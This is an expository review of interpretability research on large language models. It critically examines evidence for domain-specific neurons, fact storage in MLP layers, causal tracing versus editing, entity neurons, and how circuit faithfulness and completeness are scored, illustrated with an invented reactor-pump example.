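A probe can succeed on vocabulary alone. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish questions about two opposite classes of drug, such as adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists. The probes used the summed activations of the tokens in the class name. They were almost perfect at every layer and did best before the first layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the drug classes is already present there. A simpler explanation is that the probes only had to tell one fixed phrase from another, and they would probably distinguish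 "red kettles" from "blue kettles" just as well.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, made it harder for single words to explain their result. They ran 8,617 hospital discharge summaries through eleven models and sorted them into 17 broad groups of disease, using the diagnosis codes that hospital staff had assigned. Instead of neurons, they studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes a layer's activations using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each disease group, they picked the ten features that best separated its summaries from the rest, and then changed the text:

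| Text | Features active, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full discharge summary | 10 |
| Name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the disease group | 1.3–2.9 |
| Summary from a neighbouring disease group | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport or food | at most 0.016 |

The ranges in the middle rows are averages for the Qwen models. A bare label is much shorter than a summary, so a feature has fewer chances to fire on it. The neighbouring summaries are a fairer comparison because they have the same format and a similar length, and they rule out features that respond to hospital prose in general. But a feature could still be responding to a combination of words, since a summary about heart failure contains dozens of words that rarely appear in one about pneumonia.

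### Switching domain neurons off

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether removing these neurons harms performance. For each group of text, they set the top 10% of neurons in every layer to zero and gave the model tasks from the matching subject. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to at most 0.4% in all six models, including one that had solved 98% of the problems on one benchmark. Removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points on any task.

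These large losses support the claim of harm, but Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the matching subject, so we don't know whether the harm is specific to that subject. A model without its code neurons might also fail at history, or be unable to write a sentence. The overlap between sets is good reason to suspect broad damage. At the 6.25% threshold, only 28–40% of a set's neurons belonged to no other set, and at 12.5% only 19–25% did. Most of the neurons removed at 10% must therefore have ranked highly for at least one other group, although in some cases that group was the same subject in another format. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out broad damage, since most random neurons contribute little to anything.

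The medical result is weaker. On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, removing medical neurons lowered accuracy by 5 to 38 points in five of the models. In the sixth, an older Qwen model, accuracy rose from 15% to as much as 46%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the damaged one mostly answered "yes" or "no". Zhou and colleagues rightly exclude this case, but a fall in accuracy is also poor evidence of lost medical knowledge, because always answering "yes" scores 55% on this test and another of the intact models scored only 53%.

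Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did measure the damage to other domains. They studied four types of ability rather than fields of knowledge. These were language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They wrote or adapted 46 tasks made of paired prompts with different correct answers. They then used the gradient method to find the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

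Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets, which gives smaller figures than Zhou and colleagues' method. If the sets are the same size, these overlaps mean that two tasks shared about 23% of their neurons when they came from the same domain and about 6% when they didn't.

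They then took the neurons selected for one task and replaced their activations with the values from the other prompt in the pair while testing the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Language neurons were the most specific. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains. For social reasoning neurons, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

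This is good evidence of specific harm for the other three domains, with two qualifications. First, replacing a neuron's value with one from a prompt that has a different answer misleads the model, which does much more damage than removing the neuron's information. When Han and colleagues used average values instead, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters lost 8.0 points within formal reasoning rather than 32.9, and 1.8 within physical reasoning rather than 14.9. Second, the specificity depends on selecting very few neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the same model lost 43 points within a domain and about 17 in other domains. This makes it more likely that Zhou and colleagues' 10% sets do broad damage, although the two studies ranked neurons differently.

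Han and colleagues ran two checks for the vocabulary problem. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small older model that handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, and found almost no separation among the three kinds of reasoning. They also grouped the tasks by shared neurons and by four measures of how similar the prompts were in words or meaning. The grouping by neurons matched the four domains with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match, while none of the other groupings scored above 0.39.

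These checks cover the content of the prompts but not the form of the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks have a number as the answer, and the researchers scored neurons at the last token before it. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help the model produce a number, whatever the calculation. An experimenter could test this by posing the same arithmetic as true-or-false questions.

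### Neurons that predict errors without causing them

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for neurons that reveal when a model is about to give a wrong answer. They asked five models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions from each of six domains, including law, finance and science. For each domain, they trained a probe to predict from MLP neurons whether the model's answer was wrong. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

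The probes averaged 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. But each domain had only one benchmark, and answer formats varied between benchmarks, so the probes may have failed to transfer because the format changed. Transfer worked best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions, which fits this explanation because those are the two benchmarks with multiple-choice questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest instead that both subjects need structured logic.

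Some probes did much worse than guessing in a new domain, with an AUROC as low as 0.21. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that a neuron can help in one domain and interfere in another. A neuron that merely promotes the word "yes" could produce the same result if "yes" is usually wrong in one benchmark and usually right in another.

Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three of the models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Tripling the neurons' activity had no larger effect. So the evidence supports the first claim, about activity, but not the second. The probe's list of neurons was also not very stable. Retraining the probe with a different random seed gave lists that overlapped by 47% on average, by the measure Han and colleagues used. When several neurons carry similar information, the probe can use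 any of them, so a neuron can be on the list even if the model doesn't depend on it.

### Turning a domain up

Other researchers strengthen a domain's components and check whether the answers improve. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with whole experts, chosen by a method related to the entropy method. It scores an expert in a domain as (1 − *H*) × *A*, where *A* is how often the router picks the expert and *H* is the average of −*p* log *p*, with *p* being the weight the expert receives when picked. *H* measures how decisively the router chooses within one domain, not how activity is spread across domains. An expert that was always picked with a weight of 0.9 would score about 0.9 in every domain, so only comparing scores between domains can show that an expert is specialised.

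In the DeepSeek-MoE model, scaling up the domain experts' routing scores by a factor such as 1.2 raised emotion-recognition accuracy from 60.8% to 62.4%, and scaling them down lowered it to 55.6%. This suggests that weakening whole experts reduces accuracy, but each expert contains many neurons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of individual neurons.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for experts that are often active on a subject and mainly process the tokens that matter most to the model's predictions. They tripled the routing weight of the top-scoring mathematics expert in each of ten models, and results on a sample of mathematics questions improved by 3% to 45%. One expert can therefore strongly influence mathematical answers. The improvement is evidence that the expert specializes in mathematics only if boosting an equally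 active expert helps less, and if the boost helps mathematics more than other subjects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made comparisons of this kind. For each disease group, they computed a direction in the residual stream:

direction = *D* × (mean feature activity inside the group − mean outside it)

where *D* is the matrix that turns features back into activations. This is the activation-difference method applied to features. They added the direction to the model's activations while it chose a disease group for a new summary. In the five Qwen models, the probability of the correct choice rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. In the six Gemma models, the gain was at most 2 points, and in two of them it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

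Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the disease directions with directions built from shuffled labels, directions for the wrong disease group, random directions, and directions that raise the score of the answer letter itself. The last comparison matters because a direction could improve the score simply by pushing the model towards the letter "C". They found that the disease directions were almost unrelated to the letter directions, and that adding the letter directions didn't reproduce the effect. Random directions did produce some of it, accounting for roughly a third of the 7-point gain in Qwen3-8B.

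When three models wrote diagnoses in their own words, steering towards the correct group gave one or two more correct diagnoses per hundred, and steering towards the wrong group made the answers worse. These experiments show that the directions can influence a diagnosis, but not that the model needs them or that they are sufficient to produce one. The effect also depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-8B, steering at the most responsive layer changed the answers more than ten times as much as steering at other layers where the disease group was equally easy to read from the activations.

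Khwaja and colleagues came closer to testing sufficiency. They changed the drug class in a two-choice question so that the other answer became correct, then copied in activations from the original question. Copying the outputs of about ten consecutive early MLP blocks at the tokens of the class name restored up to 76% of the model's original preference on average. But early activations at those tokens closely reflect the words, so the intervention is much like editing the question. It shows that a large group of layers is sufficient to carry the name of a drug class. Copying a single MLP block had little effect, and Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify a circuit.

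### Separating expertise from its correlates

Candidate reactor neurons should be tested on text from different sources than the text used to select them. Zhou and colleagues split each group at random, so both halves came from the same datasets and shared their house styles. A stricter test would select neurons using one plant's manuals and check them on another regulator's accident reports. The researcher should also repeat the selection with tables, multiple-choice questions and plain prose, and keep only the neurons selected every time.

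A researcher can match vocabulary by using the same words in a different order. The model should complete "The HPCI pump, unlike the LPCI pump, runs on" with "steam", and with "electricity" when the two names are swapped. A neuron that only responds to reactor terms, regardless of their order, has the same total activity on both sentences. Activation patching between the two sentences then identifies the neurons that distinguish the pumps.

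The best comparison for the ablation is a set of neurons from another technical field, such as aviation, with the same number in each layer and similar typical activity. The researcher removes each set in turn and tests the model on both subjects. If removing the reactor neurons lowers the reactor score by 20 points and the aviation score by 18, only 2 points of the damage are specific to reactors. If the drops are 20 and 2, and removing the aviation neurons produces the reverse pattern, general damage no longer plausibly explains the results.

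The researcher should also test the model on everyday questions, grammar and following a requested format. For each test, they should count how often the model gives each possible answer. Otherwise, a shift from "maybe" to "yes" can be mistaken for a gain in medical knowledge.

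## Where single facts are stored, and tests by editing

Single facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to trace because each has a subject, a relation and one right answer, whereas a field such as reactor safety has no clear boundary. They are also the kind researchers have studied most. Besides switching off parts of a model, researchers have rewritten a fact at the place where the model seems to store it and checked whether the answer changes. The first results suggested that each fact sits in a few neurons or layers. In later experiments, edits also succeeded in places where, according to the tracing methods, the fact isn't stored.

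### MLP blocks as a memory

The idea that MLP blocks store facts owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each MLP neuron has two vectors of weights. Its key, from the first matrix, determines which inputs activate it. Its value, from the second matrix, is what it adds to the residual stream when active. Without the bias terms, the block computes

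MLP(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of neuron *i*, and *f* is the nonlinear function. A neuron that stored the reactor fact would have a key that matches text about the HPCI pump and a value that raises the score for "steam".

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, but the patterns, such as "ends with the word *substitutes*" or "is about TV shows", were much less specific than facts. A typical input also activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual neuron. So "key-value memory" accurately describes the arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that each fact has its own neuron.

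### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They scored each neuron by

Attr = *w̄* ∫₀¹ (∂*P*(*αw̄*)/∂*w*) d*α*

where *w̄* is the neuron's normal activation and *P*(*w*) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is *w*. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to normal. If everything else stays fixed, the total is just *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), the probability lost by zeroing that neuron. For example, if the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 60%, and 45% with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.15. Dai and colleagues then kept only neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

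This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is low partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. Zeroing the neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The fall is unsurprising, since the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability.

Dai and colleagues' other results are better evidence. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. They tried to change facts by editing these neurons' value vectors, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. The chosen neurons clearly influence the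 model's answer, but about two-thirds of the edits failed.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the attribution on a tiny sample, 20 prompts in one layer, and gets a very different result. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt came from the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. If these neurons stored particular facts, they should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Zeroing the top 20 also raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that these neurons promote common function words, while attention supplies the fact. But by the formula, zeroing a high-scoring neuron alone should lower the probability, so either the neurons interact or the repeat scored them differently.

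### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Applied to the reactor pump, it would take three runs:

1. Run the model on "The High-Pressure Coolant Injection pump runs on" and save every activation. Suppose "steam" has a probability of 60%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the pump's name and run the model again. Suppose "steam" falls to 5%.
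3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value. Suppose "steam" recovers to 27%.

The total effect of the noise is 60 − 5 = 55 points. The restored activation has an indirect effect of 27 − 5 = 22 points, so it recovers 40% of the loss.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

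However, the noise hides everything about the subject, including that it is a pump. Restoring an activation that carries only "this is some kind of reactor pump" might therefore recover part of the probability of "steam", even if the activation doesn't contain the specific fact. Swapping in the low-pressure pump's name instead of adding noise avoids this problem.

The layer to which a fact is traced can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. Further training can change the layer too. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose layers for editing, reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. An engineer who traced a fact in a base model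 would have to trace it again after fine-tuning.

To test their storage hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of one MLP block, *W*, as the memory. The key *k* is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser finds a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then replaces the matrix with

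*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

where *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to *v* − *Wk*. The new matrix gives exactly *v* for the key *k*, and changes the output for other keys as little as possible.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at the traced location is no evidence that the fact was stored there before.

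### When tracing and editing disagree

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how much a ROME edit at the same layer raised the probability of a new, false answer.

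At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation, even when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing.

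Hase and colleagues point out that a site can mediate recall without being the best place to edit, because tracing measures where activations carry the information, while editing measures where a change can override it. Suppose layers 12 to 16 together add 5 points to the score for "steam". An edit at layer 6 that adds 12 points to the score for "electricity" will change the answer, although the original fact is still intact in the later layers. The edit's success therefore neither refutes nor confirms the tracing result.

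Redundancy could also explain part of the mismatch. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that a name must pass through before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the layers outside a candidate set activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates and checked that the model still answered "German". The necessary sets usually contained several layers with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually longer and reaching into later layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed by changing a necessary step in recall, wherever the fact is stored.

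Tracing and editing results do agree in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing and editing results matched closely in LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98, but only weakly in Dream, at 0.33. In models that take speech as input, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that edits work better at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. Tracing can therefore guide editing in some models, but researchers have to check this for each one.

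Any claim that a successful edit confirms a location also needs a comparison with edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this for truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact. They used a probe to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads. A standard intervention on these heads made answers more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads mostly did not. But when they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The chosen heads' advantage in the first comparison was therefore mostly due to how well the standard intervention suited them.

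### The same methods applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammatical agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron turned up for every pair of "these" or "those" with a noun. By the method's own measures, grammar was about as localised as facts and was found in the same upper layers.

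Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. However, zeroing the selected neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

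Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME edits change related answers as a real change in knowledge should. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. ROME made the direct change in at least 96% of cases, but did much worse on reversed statements and related wordings.

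This is strong evidence against the claim that such an edit broadly changes what the model knows, but weaker evidence against the claim that MLP blocks store facts. ROME writes a record under the key "Canada", so a lookup that starts from "Rome" wouldn't be expected to find it. Similarly, finding grammar with the same method doesn't prove that facts are absent from MLP neurons, since an MLP block could hold both. But it does mean that the method can't distinguish a fact from a habit of word use. A reactor neuron found this way might link "HPCI" with "steam" only because the two words often occur together.

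### From sites to pathways

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the connections as well as the parts. They treated GPT-2 medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. They then went through the edges, replacing what each one carries with zero, and scored it by

*S* = log *P*(answer, edge present) − log *P*(answer, edge removed)

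If the score was below a threshold, they removed the edge permanently. The remaining edges formed the circuit for one type of knowledge, such as the languages of countries.

The circuit described for "The official language of France is" includes one attention head that responds to the word "language" and another that brings information from "France" to the end of the sentence. The MLP block in layer 17 combines these, and "French" becomes the leading candidate. This is much closer to an explanation than a list of neurons, because it describes how the model uses both the relation and the subject.

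The circuits contained less than 10% of the graph but kept most of the model's performance on the facts used to build them. The right answer was among the ten most likely words 98% of the time with the full model and 73% with the circuit alone. On new facts of the same types, the full model averaged 44% and the circuits 47%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

These averages hide large differences. For the colour of the inside of fruits, the score on new facts fell from 93% to 13%, while for the languages of countries it rose from 16% to 75%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the second score rose because removing other components reduced noise. But a circuit that promotes common languages for every country would also often get the right one into the top ten, without storing which language belongs to which country. To rule this out, an experimenter could check whether the circuit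 ranks French above German for France and below it for Austria.

### Neurons for names

Interest in single neurons has since returned in a different form. In April 2026, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the question about it. They gave each model many prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and scored every neuron by

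*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

where *z* is the neuron's activation at the end of the name, measured relative to its activation on general text. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly and consistently. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's activation by negative numbers, down to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Overall, 131 of the 200 neurons passed this test. The test is harsher than ordinary ablation because a negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's usual output, so the model may depend on these neurons less than the result suggests.

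Yona and colleagues also tested the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activations of all the entities, and then turned on one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a right answer appeared among its top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they turned on another entity's neuron or none. This is impressive for a single neuron, but they tried nine strengths for each entity and used the best one, which makes success more likely.

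The results were much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Both tests succeeded for 37.5% of entities in Qwen2.5-7B but only 2.5% in Llama and Mistral. The neurons are stable within Qwen2.5, since the version tuned to follow instructions had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

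It is also unclear how precisely the neurons identify an entity. The method found the same neuron for "Paris" in several scripts, and the same neuron for "FBI" and the agency's full name, so these neurons respond to more than spelling. But in the published list for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Some neurons may respond to the last word of a name.

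Even a perfect entity cell would only identify the HPCI pump. Later parts of the model would still have to supply the fact that it runs on steam.

### From a fact to a procedure

Suppose an operating procedure requires starting the HPCI pump if the water level falls below 3 metres (an invented figure). To follow it, a model has to recall the threshold, read the current level from the prompt, compare the two and choose the action. Only the first step is factual recall. A model that merely associates "water level" with "start the pump" would give the right answer whenever the level is low, without comparing the level to the threshold.

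There is much less evidence about how models carry out the other steps. Hase and colleagues warn that their results cover short factual statements and may not extend to other forms of knowledge. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) reports that factual recall is localised in the model it studies, while reasoning by association is spread across the network. If procedures are also spread out, a method that looks for one site would find where the threshold is stored but miss how the model makes the decision.

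Editing offers a way to test whether the recalled threshold controls the decision. An experimenter could change it from 3 metres to 2.5 and ask the model what to do at three levels:

| Water level | Correct action before the edit | Correct action after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | Start the pump | Start the pump |
| 2.7 m | Start the pump | Don't start it |
| 3.2 m | Don't start it | Don't start it |

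Only the answer at 2.7 metres should change. Existing methods may well fail this test. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change one man's home country from France to China, then asked for the official currency of his home country. The model answered "China", repeating the new fact instead of using it to find the currency.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory, which reads a fact from the same location whether a question is direct or takes two steps. One edit can change both answers only if they draw on the same location. In an ordinary transformer, an engineer would have to establish that they do for each rule. If the edited model recites the new threshold but still starts the pump at 2.7 metres, the edit has not changed how the model decides when to start the pump.

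## How a circuit is extracted and scored

A successful edit shows that changing one site can change an answer, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the question to the answer. A circuit should describe that process. Researchers now usually extract circuits with software that ranks every part of a model by its effect on the output and keeps the highest-ranked parts. The score they report depends on which parts they kept and, to a surprising degree, on how they ran the test.

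### From a behaviour to a ranked list

For the reactor pump, the procedure would go like this:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as naming what drives an emergency pump.
2. Write pairs of inputs that differ only in what decides the answer, such as "The High-Pressure Coolant Injection pump runs on" and the same sentence with "Low-Pressure".
3. Choose an output measure. The usual one is the logit difference, *m* = logit("steam") − logit("electricity").
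4. Score every node or edge by how much it affects *m*.
5. Keep the parts with the highest scores.
6. Ablate everything else and measure *m* again, on pairs that played no part in the scoring.

Arora and colleagues followed these steps for subject-verb agreement. They scored neurons on 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They measured how strongly the model favored the right verb form over the wrong one.

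The exact way to score an edge is to patch it with its value from the other input:

score = average of (*m* with the edge patched − *m* normally)

An edge that supports the right answer gets a large negative score. Exact patching has to run the model again for every edge, and Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 386,713 edges in a Llama model with only a billion parameters. In their tests on GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller model, exact patching took about five hours to find a circuit for one sentence, while gradient methods took less than ten seconds.

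The gradient methods score a part by multiplying the change in its value by the slope of *m*, as in the search for domain neurons. But the score can be wrong if the slope is taken at a single point. Suppose a part's value goes from 0 on the low-pressure sentence to 4 on the high-pressure one, which raises *m* by 3. If the whole rise happens while the part's value is between 0 and 2, the slope at 4 is zero, and so is the score. Integrated gradients, the technique behind the search for knowledge neurons, avoid this by averaging the slope between the two inputs. Here the average slope is 0.75, which gives the correct score of 4 × 0.75 = 3.

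Even exact patching can rank parts wrongly if it tests them one at a time. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, a group of attention heads copies the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if an experimenter disables that group. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that patching the main group had an effect of 0.14 and patching the backups 0.74, which would rank the backups first. When they held some later components at their normal values so that these couldn't compensate, the main group scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

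Some newer methods therefore learn a ranking by testing whole sets of parts. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) pick a random circuit size at each training step, mostly keep that many of the top-ranked parts, and mostly patch the rest. They then adjust the ranking to bring the output closer to the right answer. After one training run, a researcher can use the ranking to extract a circuit of any size.

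### Faithfulness and completeness

The two standard scores compare the circuit with the full model and with a model in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (*m* of circuit alone − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of full model − *m* with everything ablated)

completeness = (*m* of the rest alone − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of full model − *m* with everything ablated)

"The rest" is the model without the circuit. Faithfulness should be 1. Completeness should be 0, despite its name, because removing the circuit should remove all of the behaviour.

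Suppose a researcher extracts a circuit for the pump question and gets these invented results:

| What is left running | *m* | "Steam" compared with "electricity" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 55 times as likely |
| Circuit alone | 3.3 | 27 times as likely |
| The rest alone | 1.9 | 7 times as likely |
| Nothing (everything ablated) | 0.5 | 1.6 times as likely |

Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, which many researchers would consider good. Completeness is (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4, so components outside the circuit also contribute to the answer. With the circuit removed, the model's output still strongly favors "steam". An engineer using the circuit to predict the model's failures would get this case wrong.

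The two scores also add up to 1.2. They would add up to exactly 1 if the circuit and the rest of the model made separate, additive contributions. The excess suggests that their contributions overlap, for example because the rest of the model contains a backup for the circuit.

Circuits for simple behaviours can score well on both measures. Arora and colleagues came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement with about 200 neurons, few enough for a person to read through. But when they started from the 1,000 top-scoring neurons and kept only the most important connections (edges), they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read through.

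A completeness near 0 can also mean that the circuit contains machinery the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks:

net = damage to the chosen task − average damage to the other tasks

Damage is 1 − completeness, capped at 1 for the chosen task. An improvement on another task counts as zero damage. In the pump example, the damage is 0.6. If removing the same circuit does an average damage of 0.5 to grammar and arithmetic, the net score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Most of the experiments on domain neurons lacked this comparison with other tasks.

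### Six choices in an ablation test

"Ablate everything else" leaves a lot open. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out six choices that a researcher has to make:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
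| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another input (resampling) |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on the altered input |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Suppose an attention head passes the word "high-pressure" to two neurons, and only one of them belongs to the circuit. Node ablation can only keep or remove the head's output for both neurons together. Edge ablation can cut one connection and keep the other, so it tests a more precise claim.

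What the experiment measures depends on which sentence is run and which parts of the model are changed. A researcher can run the high-pressure sentence and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run the low-pressure sentence and insert the circuit's values from the high-pressure run. Both test whether the circuit is enough to produce "steam", but the second test is easier to pass because parts outside the circuit may have helped compute the inserted values.

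Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the best-known IOI circuit, which other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 Small. In the original test, which ablated nodes with mean values and treated each token position separately, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, while resampling and ablating at every position gave lower ones. With edges and separate positions, the median was well over 100%, which is awkward because this version of the test best matches the discoverers' claims about the circuit.

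The order of the arithmetic also matters. Averaging the logit differences first and then computing a percentage gives a lower result than computing a percentage for each sentence and averaging those. If the full model has a lead of only 0.01 on a sentence and the circuit has a lead of 1, that sentence scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The average therefore hides a lot of disagreement between the circuit and the full model on individual sentences, which matters to an operator who asks one question at a time.

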